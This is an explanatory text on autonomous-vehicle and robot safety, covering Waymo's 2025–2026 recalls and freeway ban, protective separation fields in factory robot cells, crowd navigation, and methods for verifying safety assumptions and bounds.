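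Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that it sped up despite signs and lights, and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

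Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and NHTSA received Waymo's recall notice for 3,871 cars on 17 June. A robotaxi recall usually means new software or limits on where the cars may drive, since the company owns the whole fleet.

According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone and/or "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo does not state how many of the seven cars each cause applies to, which matters because the two causes need different repairs. For example, a planner might give 40 penalty points for braking hard behind a merging lorry and 30 for driving into a closed lane. It would pick the closed lane even when certain that the lane was closed, so a better detector would change nothing. If the penalty for a closed lane were 100, the planner would enter only when it estimated the probability of a closure at below 40%.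 A detector that reported 30% for a real closure would then send the car into it, and a more accurate one could prevent that.

Waymo's update was meant to correct both faults. It improved recognition and gave construction zones a higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, which does little harm if the detection is wrong. Outside the car, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

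Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported a wider return on 29 July, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. In September, Waymo added freeways in Austin, Texas.

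On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were driving in front of traffic on Interstate 280 to slow it down, a maneuver called a traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

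On 6 November, Waymo reduced the area where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, three more cars drove into a zone marked by cones on 9 November, and the company added more limits over the next two days. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere else (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

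On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, this time covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, besides the three on 9 November. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

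Waymo says that nobody was hurt, no car collided with anything, and these were "largely isolated incidents" in unusual circumstances. The DMV called them recurring and pointed out that they continued after the corrections made in response to the May incidents. The DMV's argument is stronger, because eleven entries in 40 days, after an update meant to prevent them, are hard to call isolated. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety, because a closed lane is one of the few places on a freeway where people work on foot, and whether anyone is standing in the car's path may be a matter of luck.

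How well the monitor works is harder to judge from outside the company, because the June filing gives neither the number of closures the cars met nor the number of false alarms. Waymo provides over half a million rides a week, so 11 entries are a tiny share of its trips, but most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. The cars handled 98.9% of closures correctly if they met 1,000 in those 40 days, and 99.989% if they met 100,000.

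### Cars that detected the problem and drove on

In several other cases, the car's sensors had detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company immediately used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

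Also in May, a Waymo correctly stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to do so. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software had not kept the stop command in force while the officer was out of sight. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company completed an update for this fault on 6 November. To handle such cases, a monitor needs to keep an alarm active until there is evidence that its cause has gone.

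US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on. Monitoring the weather or maps could not have detected this problem, because the change was in the car's own software.

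Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and they found the cause in October. The company dates the start of the problem to 22 September. The corrected software reached the last car on 17 November, and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December.

On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district at the times when pupils get on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused and had received its 20th citation of the school year after the update (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo maintained that the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

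On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils. Three other drivers passed the bus. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Another driver went past, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence but no probable cause yet.

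Here the car had responded correctly, and the human check made things worse. The remote agent's answer should probably have carried less weight. Wrongly telling a car to go can endanger a child, while telling it to stay put may only delay it a few minutes. A designer could therefore let one person's answer keep a car stationary, but require a second person or the car's own sensors to confirm that the lights are off before it moves.

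The January case also shows how violations can continue after a software fix has worked as designed. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 recall had been adequate. NHTSA said "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

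That counts in its favour, since the bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it.

### What an alarm should trigger

The mildest response is to slow down. On a dry road, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 59 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour and 29 metres from 45. Slowing down also gives the car more time to find out what is ahead, but the car is still driving towards the danger, as in the flood. On a freeway, a slow car may also be hit from behind. Slowing down therefore needs a time limit, after which the car must either confirm that the way is clear or leave the road.

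Narrowing the service area prevents the encounter if the company can predict where it would happen. Waymo's limits of 6 November did not prevent the three entries on 9 November. A company can exclude a planned closure by changing its map, but it cannot map an emergency closure in advance. Excluding every freeway solves this problem but sends passengers onto slower streets with more pedestrians.

Human help is often too slow. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points to the delay in contacting remote staff when a car is travelling at 70 miles per hour. If an answer takes five seconds, the car travels 156 metres in that time. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped safely, like the one facing the school bus.

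Call volume is another difficulty. If 1,000 cars on freeways asked for help at every alarm in the base-rate example, they would send 5,400 requests an hour. At half a minute per request, answering them would occupy 45 people continuously. In this example, 99% of requests would concern an open lane, and someone who has just answered "open" dozens of times may give the same answer for a closed lane. Filtering out false alarms before they reach a person therefore makes the remaining answers more reliable and reduces staffing costs.

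Withdrawing the machines is the surest response and the most expensive. It can create hazards if a whole fleet stops at once, as when Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. It also tends to come late. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, the day after seven cars had driven into active construction. When the cars drove in, only luck or their other safeguards could have protected the workers.

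Ending a withdrawal from freeways requires evidence that the cars can handle closed lanes, which they don't encounter there while they stay off freeways. The DMV will review its order once Waymo can show that its driverless cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads toward traffic cones.

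## Choosing how cautious the machine should be

Taking every self-driving car off the freeway keeps them out of closed lanes, but it also ends the service there. Most decisions about caution are smaller, such as how wide a gap a robot leaves or how slowly it passes a door. Some affect only how much time or space the machine uses, while others change the risk to people. The two kinds are easy to confuse because either can make a machine faster.

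Engineers can choose among safety envelopes that all satisfy the same bound. The delivery robot may pass a shop doorway at 1 metre per second if it keeps 1.5 metres away, or at 2.2 metres per second if the pavement is wide enough to keep 3.6 metres away. The bound covers the same people in both cases, so the choice affects only how long the trip takes and how much room the robot needs.

Engineers can also make a less cautious assumption. If they assume that people leave shops at no more than 1 metre per second instead of 1.5, the same formula lets the robot pass at 1.28 metres per second with 1.5 metres of clearance. This makes the robot more than a quarter faster, but the bound no longer covers anyone who comes out at a brisk walk.

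Engineers can tell which kind of choice they are making by listing the people and movements that the bound covers before and after the change. If anyone on the first list is missing from the second, the risk has changed.

### A smaller protective field in two factories

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose among envelopes that satisfy the same bound. They tested their method in two robot cells already in production, where a laser scanner monitors a protective field on the floor and the robot stops when anyone enters it.

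The field has to be at least as wide as the protective separation distance, which grows with the robot's speed. A large field therefore allows the robot to move fast, but it may extend into an aisle where everyone who walks past stops the robot. With a smaller field, the robot stops less often but has to move more slowly or brake harder. Harder braking with a heavy load may put too much strain on the drive, the fixture or the workpiece.

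The researchers put a depth camera in each cell and recorded people's movements over several shifts. Software then replays the recorded walks against each possible field and counts the stops that it would have caused. It recommends the field with the lowest value of

c_s λ + c_p(1 − v/v_nom)

Here λ is the number of stops per hour, v is the highest speed the field allows, and v_nom is the robot's normal speed. The constants c_s and c_p convert both terms into lost time. In the invented example below, c_s is the 12 seconds lost at each stop, and c_p is the 3,600 seconds in an hour.

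| Robot speed | Stops per hour | Lost through stops (s) | Lost through slowness (s) | Total lost per hour (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 48 | 1,440 | 1,488 |
| 80% | 20 | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| 100% | 90 | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |

The middle setting loses the least time. The sum counts a little time twice, because a stopped robot loses nothing by being slow, but correcting for this doesn't change the order. Full speed is best if the robot restarts quickly enough to lose less than about 10 seconds per stop, and the slowest setting is best if it loses more than 45 seconds. If half the passers-by took another route, full speed would lose only 540 seconds an hour, so painting a walkway on the floor might save more time than adjusting the robot.

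In one of the two cells, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. For the robot arm in the earlier worked example, the same reduction would lower the permitted speed from 0.98 to 0.77 metres per second. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative because they studied only two cells and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing the full data. They report no control cell, so some of the 9% rise may have had other causes.

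The camera has no connection to the robot's controls. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation, and the laser scanner enforces whichever field the engineer installs. If the camera miscounts people, the company may get a less productive field, but the workers keep the same protection.

This is true only if every field on the list satisfies the separation formula. An engineer might also be tempted to shrink the field without slowing the robot because the recordings show that hardly anybody walks there. That would weaken an assumption and put the rare person who does walk there at risk.

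The productivity gain persuaded few firms. The researchers found no test customers besides the two companies, and even those were reluctant to change a design that had passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 66% of respondents said that safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running.

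Bajrami and colleagues conclude that companies should choose the field before the cell starts work. But they point out that nobody knows the traffic at that stage and that a good setting for one cell may not suit another. A company could record the site before it installs the robot, although people may walk differently once the robot is there.

### Why laboratories report larger gains

Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, replaced the fixed zone around a robot arm with one that changes as the arm moves. Their software repeatedly computes how quickly the motors can stop the arm, and counts only the arm's speed towards the person. In simulations, the fixed zone was based on a stopping time of 0.40 seconds and had a radius of 1.58 metres. With the changing zone, the stopping time averaged 0.10 seconds and the radius was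 about 0.3 metres.

The table compares the savings with those from the factories and those from Bricher and Müller, who used cameras to slow a robot arm only when a worker was close. A productivity gain of 9% means about 8% less time per part.

| Study | Test | Compared with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajrami and colleagues | Two working cells | Previous field | 8% |
| Bricher and Müller | One person, one screwing task | Laser scanner | 15% |
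| Bricher and Müller | One person, one screwing task | Constant low speed | 35% |
| Scalera and colleagues | One run with a real arm | Earlier changing zone | 26.5% |
| Scalera and colleagues | One run with a real arm | Fixed zone | 60.8% |
| Scalera and colleagues | Average of 100 simulations | Earlier changing zone | 8% |
| Scalera and colleagues | Average of 100 simulations | Fixed zone | 59% |

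The 26.5% figure comes from a single run, and the average over 100 simulations is less than a third of that. The saving against a fixed zone is much the same in both tests, but it depends on how often somebody gets in the way. In the simulations, a person kept walking into the arm's reach, so the arm with the fixed zone stood still 61% of the time. Scalera, Lozer and Gasparetto (2024) also asked 27 volunteers to enter the robot's workspace repeatedly in a later experiment, *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*. A method that avoids needless stops can't save more time than those stops take up, so if they take up a tenth of a factory shift, it can save at most a tenth of the shift.

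Researchers also often assume better sensing in laboratory tests than a factory has. The simulated arm reacts within 5 milliseconds, the time a person takes to walk 8 millimetres. Even the quickest of Bricher and Müller's camera methods can take about 60 times as long, and by then a person may have walked further than the radius of the changing zone. Bajrami and colleagues say the difference also arises because their method sets the field once and leaves the robot's controller unchanged.

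Some of the gain in Bricher and Müller's test may come from a weaker bound, because their cameras can miss people and their gaps leave out most of the robot's own travel. Longer gaps would probably shrink the saving. They also ran each method only ten times, on an uncertified system.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a shorter gap when a driverless transport vehicle approaches the robot, since hitting a vehicle costs only money. A thermal camera on the arm or gripper distinguishes people from vehicles by their body heat, at distances of up to 4 metres. The robot wastes less time, but the bound now depends on the camera never mistaking a person for a vehicle. Clothes, helmets and masks hide body heat. Weight is no more reliable, because a vehicle may put 50 kilograms on each wheel and a worker carrying a load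 may put 60 on each foot.

Some improvements, such as stronger brakes or the ellipses that Li and colleagues drew instead of circles, save time or space without reducing safety. Engineers should look for such improvements before they change an assumption.

### When a crowd leaves no permitted path

In a dense crowd, a robot may be able to satisfy the bound only by standing still. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Nearly every navigation system before then predicted where people would go and then planned a route around them, according to Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*. The predictions ignored how people would react to the robot.

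Suppose a robot half a metre wide has to pass between two people whose bodies extend 0.3 metres from their centres. The people's centres must be at least 1.1 metres apart. If the software draws a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres around each person's forecast position one second ahead, the required distance grows to 1.7 metres. With a radius of 0.9 metres for forecasts three seconds ahead, it grows to 2.9 metres. The robot's centre must then stay out of a circle of 6.6 square metres around each forecast position. In a crowd with one person for every 4 square metres, the total area of these circles is larger than the floor, although some gaps may remain because the circles can overlap.

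Better forecasts shrink the circles, but Trautman and Patel explain in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that a robot could freeze even with perfect knowledge of where everybody will walk. Two people walking 1 metre apart leave no room for a robot that needs 1.1 metres. In a real crowd, each of them would move over by 5 centimetres to let the robot through.

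Trautman and Krause therefore predict all the paths together and treat the robot as a member of the crowd. Their model gives a low probability to any set of paths that brings two members too close. It predicts that people will shift slightly to let the robot through, and the robot plans to shift for them. Trautman and Patel warn that the simpler assumption that everybody will give way to the robot would make it aggressive and possibly dangerous.

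Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested an extended version of this model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a robot completed 488 runs across 6 metres of floor, controlled by different planners or by a person. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

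The planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the joint model. A third planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed down whenever a collision threatened, had no unsafe runs but couldn't get through crowds above 0.55 people per square metre. The joint model also failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

The planner that predicted each person's movement separately was more cautious and less safe. It found no acceptable path through the middle of the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions.

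The joint model works only if people notice the robot and cooperate. At first, diners hardly noticed it, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. One diner discovered that the robot turned on the spot to look for a way past, and kept stepping in front of it. That was harmless with an operator a few metres away, but the operator probably also affected how people behaved. On a pavement, a toddler, a blind person or someone reading a phone may not make way, and they would bear the risk if the robot relied on everyone to cooperate.

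A designer can avoid shifting the risk onto people nearby by using the joint model only for planning. A separate checker would still make the robot brake in time even if nobody moved out of its way. For the delivery robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second, the formula gives a required gap of 0.61 metres from someone who may walk at 1.5 metres per second. The robot would stop often in a thick crowd, but a wrong guess about cooperation would only delay it.

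A robot can also avoid places where pedestrians would leave it stuck or where it would be in their way. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where these places will be and steer the robot around them. They report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. The method relies less on people's goodwill, but it works only if there is a way around.

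### Road speed and road capacity

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) involves both kinds of choice. With the inputs used earlier, if every car in a lane keeps exactly the required gap, the lane carries about 1,940 cars an hour at 9 metres per second, 1,600 at 20 and 1,290 at 30. The gap satisfies the same bound at each speed, so a lower rush-hour speed limit could increase capacity without reducing protection, though each trip would take longer.

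Lowering the braking that the rule assumes for the front car has a different effect. The earlier change from 8 to 5 metres per second squared would raise the lane's capacity at 20 metres per second from 1,600 cars an hour to about 2,400, but the rule would no longer protect against braking harder than 5. A regulator who looked only at traffic counts would see the 50% gain but not the loss of protection.

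These figures come from the formula, not from measurements on a real road, where other drivers don't keep RSS gaps. Suppose someone pulls into the middle of a 40-metre gap and leaves the RSS car a gap of 18 metres. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the RSS car has to slow to about 16 metres per second before the gap is safe again, and the drivers behind it have to slow too. If this happens every few minutes, the cautious car may reduce the flow by more than the formula predicts. To find out by how much, engineers would have to measure how often drivers cut in.

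### Risks that caution creates

A cautious machine can shift risk onto people its risk bound doesn't cover. Suppose a self-driving car at 20 metres per second brakes for an object that isn't there. A driver follows 20 metres behind at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 8 until it stops, the driver hits it at about 12 metres per second. If it brakes at 4, the driver never comes closer than 11 metres. A check that leaves out traffic behind the car, like the one Orzechowski and colleagues use, treats both stops as equally safe. A car that brakes as hard as it can for every doubtful detection therefore endangers the drivers behind it, even when there is nothing to avoid.

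Cautious stops can also block the road for other people. Suppose 600 cars an hour use a street, and a robotaxi stops in the lane for ten minutes with no way round it. A hundred cars queue up behind it. If 1,600 cars an hour can leave once the lane is clear, the queue takes another six minutes to disappear. The robotaxi has lost ten minutes, but the other drivers have lost more than 13 hours between them, and an ambulance may be stuck in the queue too. If the company's software counts only the robotaxi's delay, the robotaxi will stop far too often.

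It is worse for many cars to stop at once than for the same number to stop at different times over a month. Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to CBS News. A single car can reasonably stop at a dark traffic light, because other drivers can usually get past it. But a power cut can turn off the lights at many junctions together, and the stopped cars may then block one another just when fire engines need the roads.

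The factories' cost rule would not account for this, because it assigns the same cost to every stop. For a fleet, the hundredth stopped car in a district may cost much more than the first. A company could limit how many of its cars may be stopped in a district's traffic lanes at once, and have the others drive slowly to the kerb while they still can.

Waymo also made the opposite mistake when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. A single caution setting will not correct a fleet that is too cautious at dark junctions and too bold beside traffic cones.

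In a factory, frequent stops may give workers a reason to disable the safeguard. At 90 stops an hour, somebody may tape over a sensor to get the work done. The calculated risk would stay the same even though the worker would no longer have any protection.

### Setting and recording the choice

A company can set the level of caution in the following order:

1. Write down the bound and its assumptions before calculating what they cost, so that the cost doesn't influence the values.
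2. List a few envelopes that satisfy the bound. Engineers have to test each one they may use, so the list should be short.
3. Measure the traffic at the site and estimate the loss under each envelope. Include the time that other people lose and any danger that a stop creates for them.
4. If even the best envelope is too slow, look for changes that keep the bound, such as better brakes, a quicker sensor or another route.
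5. Consider weakening an assumption only after that. State who would lose protection, how often they would meet the machine and how badly it could hurt them.
6. Have somebody approve the change whose budget doesn't benefit from it, and consult the people who would bear the risk.

The delivery robot needs ten seconds to pass a doorway if it allows for a running child and three if it allows only for people walking. On a route with 40 doorways, allowing only for walkers saves 280 seconds per trip.

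Suppose a child runs out in front of the robot on one trip in 1,000, and the faster robot hits the child in one of every 50 such cases. Over 250,000 trips, it would hit five children. Suppose also that four of the five contacts would happen at three of the doors, those of a school, a nursery and a toy shop. If slowing down prevents every contact, slowing at those three doors adds about 365 hours of delivery time for each contact prevented. Slowing at the other 37 adds about 18,000 hours to prevent the remaining contact.

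The company should clearly slow down at the three doors first. Whether it should also slow down at the other 37 is a question of values, because the company and its customers benefit from faster deliveries but the children who might be hit do not. A delivery firm will probably think 18,000 hours is too much time to spend preventing one child from being bruised, but the child's parents may disagree. The record should therefore include the figures along with the decision, so that others can challenge it.

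| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Bound | The robot never touches anyone while it is moving, if its assumptions hold |
| Assumption before | People leave any door at up to 4 m/s |
| Assumption after | Up to 4 m/s at three listed doors, up to 1.5 m/s at the other 37 |
| Who loses protection | Anyone who comes out of the other 37 doors faster than 1.5 m/s, mainly running children |
| Expected harm | One contact in 250,000 trips, at a robot speed of up to 1 m/s |
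| Source of the estimate | Invented here; a company would need counts from the street |
| Who gains | The company and its customers, 259 seconds per trip |
| Who bears the risk | Children on the street, who have no say in the decision |
| Who approves | A safety manager with no delivery targets, after talking to the school and residents |
| When to decide again | A shop changes hands, the route changes or the robot hits somebody |

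## Verifying the assumptions and testing the bound against the record

A company's record of its choices lists what it assumed about brakes, sensors and people. An assessor must check whether the bound follows from those assumptions and whether they are true on the street. For a machine as simple as the delivery robot, a theorem prover can settle the first question. The second requires measurement, and the answer can change with the street, the season or the software.

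### Checking each assumption

The table applies the five groups of assumptions to the robot at the shop doorway.

| Assumption | Evidence | Usual weakness | Check again after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics: braking of at least 2 m/s² | Repeated stops on every kind of paving, wet and dry, empty and loaded | Testers pick clean, level ground and new tyres | New tyres or brakes, a heavier load, a change of season |
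| Sensing: the robot detects a person within 0.2 s at the right distance | Recordings in which a second, more accurate system measures where people are | Few people who crouch, stand half hidden or wait behind glass | A new camera or mounting, any change to the perception software |
| People: nobody comes out faster than 1.5 m/s | Speeds recorded at the doors on the route | Recordings from quiet hours, or from before the robots arrived | A new shop or school, a change in how the robot drives |
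| The machine's response: a decision every 0.2 s, and brakes that obey | Logged cycle times under the heaviest computing load, and tests with faults added on purpose | Averages hide the rare slow cycle | Any change to the software or computer |
| Operating conditions: level street, ordinary shops, dry daylight | A survey of the route, and logs of where and when robots drove | Nobody tests whether the robot detects that it has left these conditions | New routes or hours, roadworks |

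An assessor should ask for the worst values as well as the averages. Suppose the control program takes 0.08 seconds on average, but one cycle in 100,000 takes half a second. At five decisions a second, a slow cycle happens about every five and a half hours. During the 0.3 seconds that the formula leaves out, a robot moving at 2.2 metres per second and a person walking towards it get 1.1 metres closer.

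A software update can invalidate several rows at once. For example, a Waymo release meant to improve predictions led the company's cars to pass stopped school buses. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) note in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* that every software change undermines the evidence gathered before it. Zhao and colleagues list the cost of rechecking a car after updates among four main obstacles to certification, and say nobody has settled whether every minor update requires repeating all the tests.

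Separating the planner from the checker reduces this work. If an update changes only the planner, the braking tests remain valid, and so does the proof, because it covers anything the planner might propose. Engineers still have to time the control cycle again, and they should watch whether people react differently to the robot's new way of driving. If the update changes perception, the old evidence about sensing no longer applies.

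### Why learned perception is the hardest link

A test engineer can measure whether a robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Person detection is harder to specify, because a one-megapixel colour image is a list of three million numbers and nobody can write a rule that picks out exactly the lists that show a person. Engineers instead train a neural network on images that people have labelled. The labels serve as the specification, but they cover only the images in the collection.

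Verification software can prove something weaker, for example that the network still detects the person in one image if every pixel changes by up to 1%. But if somebody in a dark coat takes half a step in front of a white van, pixels along the edge of the coat change from black to white, so the proof doesn't cover the new image.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, therefore left the network unproved and assumed limits on its errors. One of their two test cases was a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. Their method has four steps:

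1. Work backwards from the safety requirement and the steering program to find which camera estimates would still be safe at each true position of the car.
2. Use recorded outputs of the network to choose a simple region of such estimates that contains as many of the real ones as possible.
3. Replace the network with that region, and prove that the car is safe whichever estimate in the region the steering program receives.
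4. Measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside the region. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

The proof in the third step is strict, but the fourth step links it to the real network only through a measured frequency. The precision also varied with conditions such as lighting and road surface.

A simplified example shows what can happen outside the region. Suppose a car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side when centred in its lane, and corrects its position at a rate of half the measured offset per second. If its camera is never wrong by more than 80 centimetres, a car that starts in its lane stays there. If the camera takes ten frames per second, a 2-metre error in a single frame moves the car sideways by only 10 centimetres. If the same error lasts a full second, perhaps because the camera follows an old lane marking, the car moves 79 centimetres, almost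 to the edge of the lane.

A precision of 99% can therefore mean one harmless bad frame every ten seconds, or no errors except on one stretch of repainted road where the car always leaves its lane. An assessor needs to know how long errors last and where they occur. The car also needs an independent measurement, such as a map position, to detect when the camera estimate is wrong.

### What simulated samples can show

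When a system is too complicated for engineers to calculate its reachable set exactly, they often simulate it from many random starting states and record where it ends up. If even one simulated pedestrian who obeys every assumption reaches a place outside the calculated set, the set is too small to be a valid bound.

After N independent runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that all N succeed is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) for small p, which falls to 5% when pN is 3. For example, if none of 10,000 simulated pedestrians enters the road, then with the same confidence, at most about three in 10,000 real pedestrians would, provided they behave like the simulated ones.

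An estimate that misses very little probability is much weaker than a reachable set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that such an estimate can still miss a region far from all the samples. A narrow gap between two parked cars could be such a region if few simulated children run through it.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many independent samples it takes to get the shape right, so that no point of the true set is further than r from the estimate, and no point of the estimate is further than r from the true set. For some systems in the class they studied, every method fails with a probability above δ if it has fewer than

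(e^(LT) R/r)^n × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

samples. Here n is the number of variables that describe the system, R is the size of the set of starting states, T is the time simulated, and L limits how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. Suppose R is ten times r, LT is 1 and δ is 5%. Two variables then need at least 210 samples, four need 39,000 and six need 7.3 million. Six variables are few, since one pedestrian's position and velocity on flat ground already take up four. Simulating twice as far ahead raises the requirement for six variables to 2.9 billion.

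In Liu and colleagues' experiments, including one with a simulated robot arm, searching for informative starting states to sample reduced the number of samples needed but did not slow the growth in that number as the number of variables increased.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for failures by training software to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian. The software controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's sensor noise. At first it mostly found crashes that were hardly the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. When the researchers rewarded it for making the car break the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), it found a case in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

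Karunakaran and colleagues used a similar search at a simulated crossing, with pedestrian speeds of up to 10 metres per second. They proposed using the share of successful scenarios as the probability that the car meets its specification. That figure is useful for comparing two versions of the software under the same search. It does not estimate safety on the road, because pedestrians behave dangerously far more often in the search than on a real street.

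### Can a world model support a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for giving quantitative guarantees about AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the doorway robot, the world model contains the equations of motion and the limit of 1.5 metres per second on people's speed. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while moving, and the verifier is the theorem prover.

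The case for this approach is that a capable AI system may meet or create situations that nobody thought to test. A proof also requires the developer to state assumptions, which an assessor can then dispute.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the physical world is too complicated for such models. Nobody can measure the starting conditions completely, and many of the harms that worry people most, such as those involving human bodies or whole societies, have no adequate model. He adds that a guarantee would hold only while somebody kept inspecting the physical machine, because people can alter or damage it.

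Supporters can answer that a model does not have to be accurate if it errs on the safe side. The 3.6-metre gap relies on an upper limit to a pedestrian's speed, not on a prediction of where they will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow world models to include uncertainty, as probabilities or as ranges without probabilities. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and trigger a fallback when the two don't match.

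These replies work for braking distances but less well for a robot that carries hot tea through a nursery, where engineers may not know which effects to include. Making the model more cautious does not help if it leaves out the harm. And if engineers widen every range enough to be sure it includes the true value, the machine may be unable to move. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a general guarantee for AI systems but weaker against a narrow guarantee for a machine that can stop.

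Physical demonstrations have been narrow. The car that Althoff and Dolan drove in 2014 already had simple versions of all three components: limits on how vehicles move, a ban on overlapping with other road users, and a reachability check. Since the 2024 proposal, Wilkinson and colleagues have run their barrier filter on a real robot arm, though only in one trial. These tests show that a computer can enforce a geometric specification in real time, but they do not address the harms for which Dickson says no adequate model exists.

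### How many miles without a death?

The 3/N rule also applies to miles driven without an event, as long as the risk per mile stays constant.

About 1.2 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024, according to NHTSA's estimate, and early figures for 2025 suggest about 1.1. To show that it is no worse than the lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the upper limit on the fleet's death rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the required distance to about 430 million miles.

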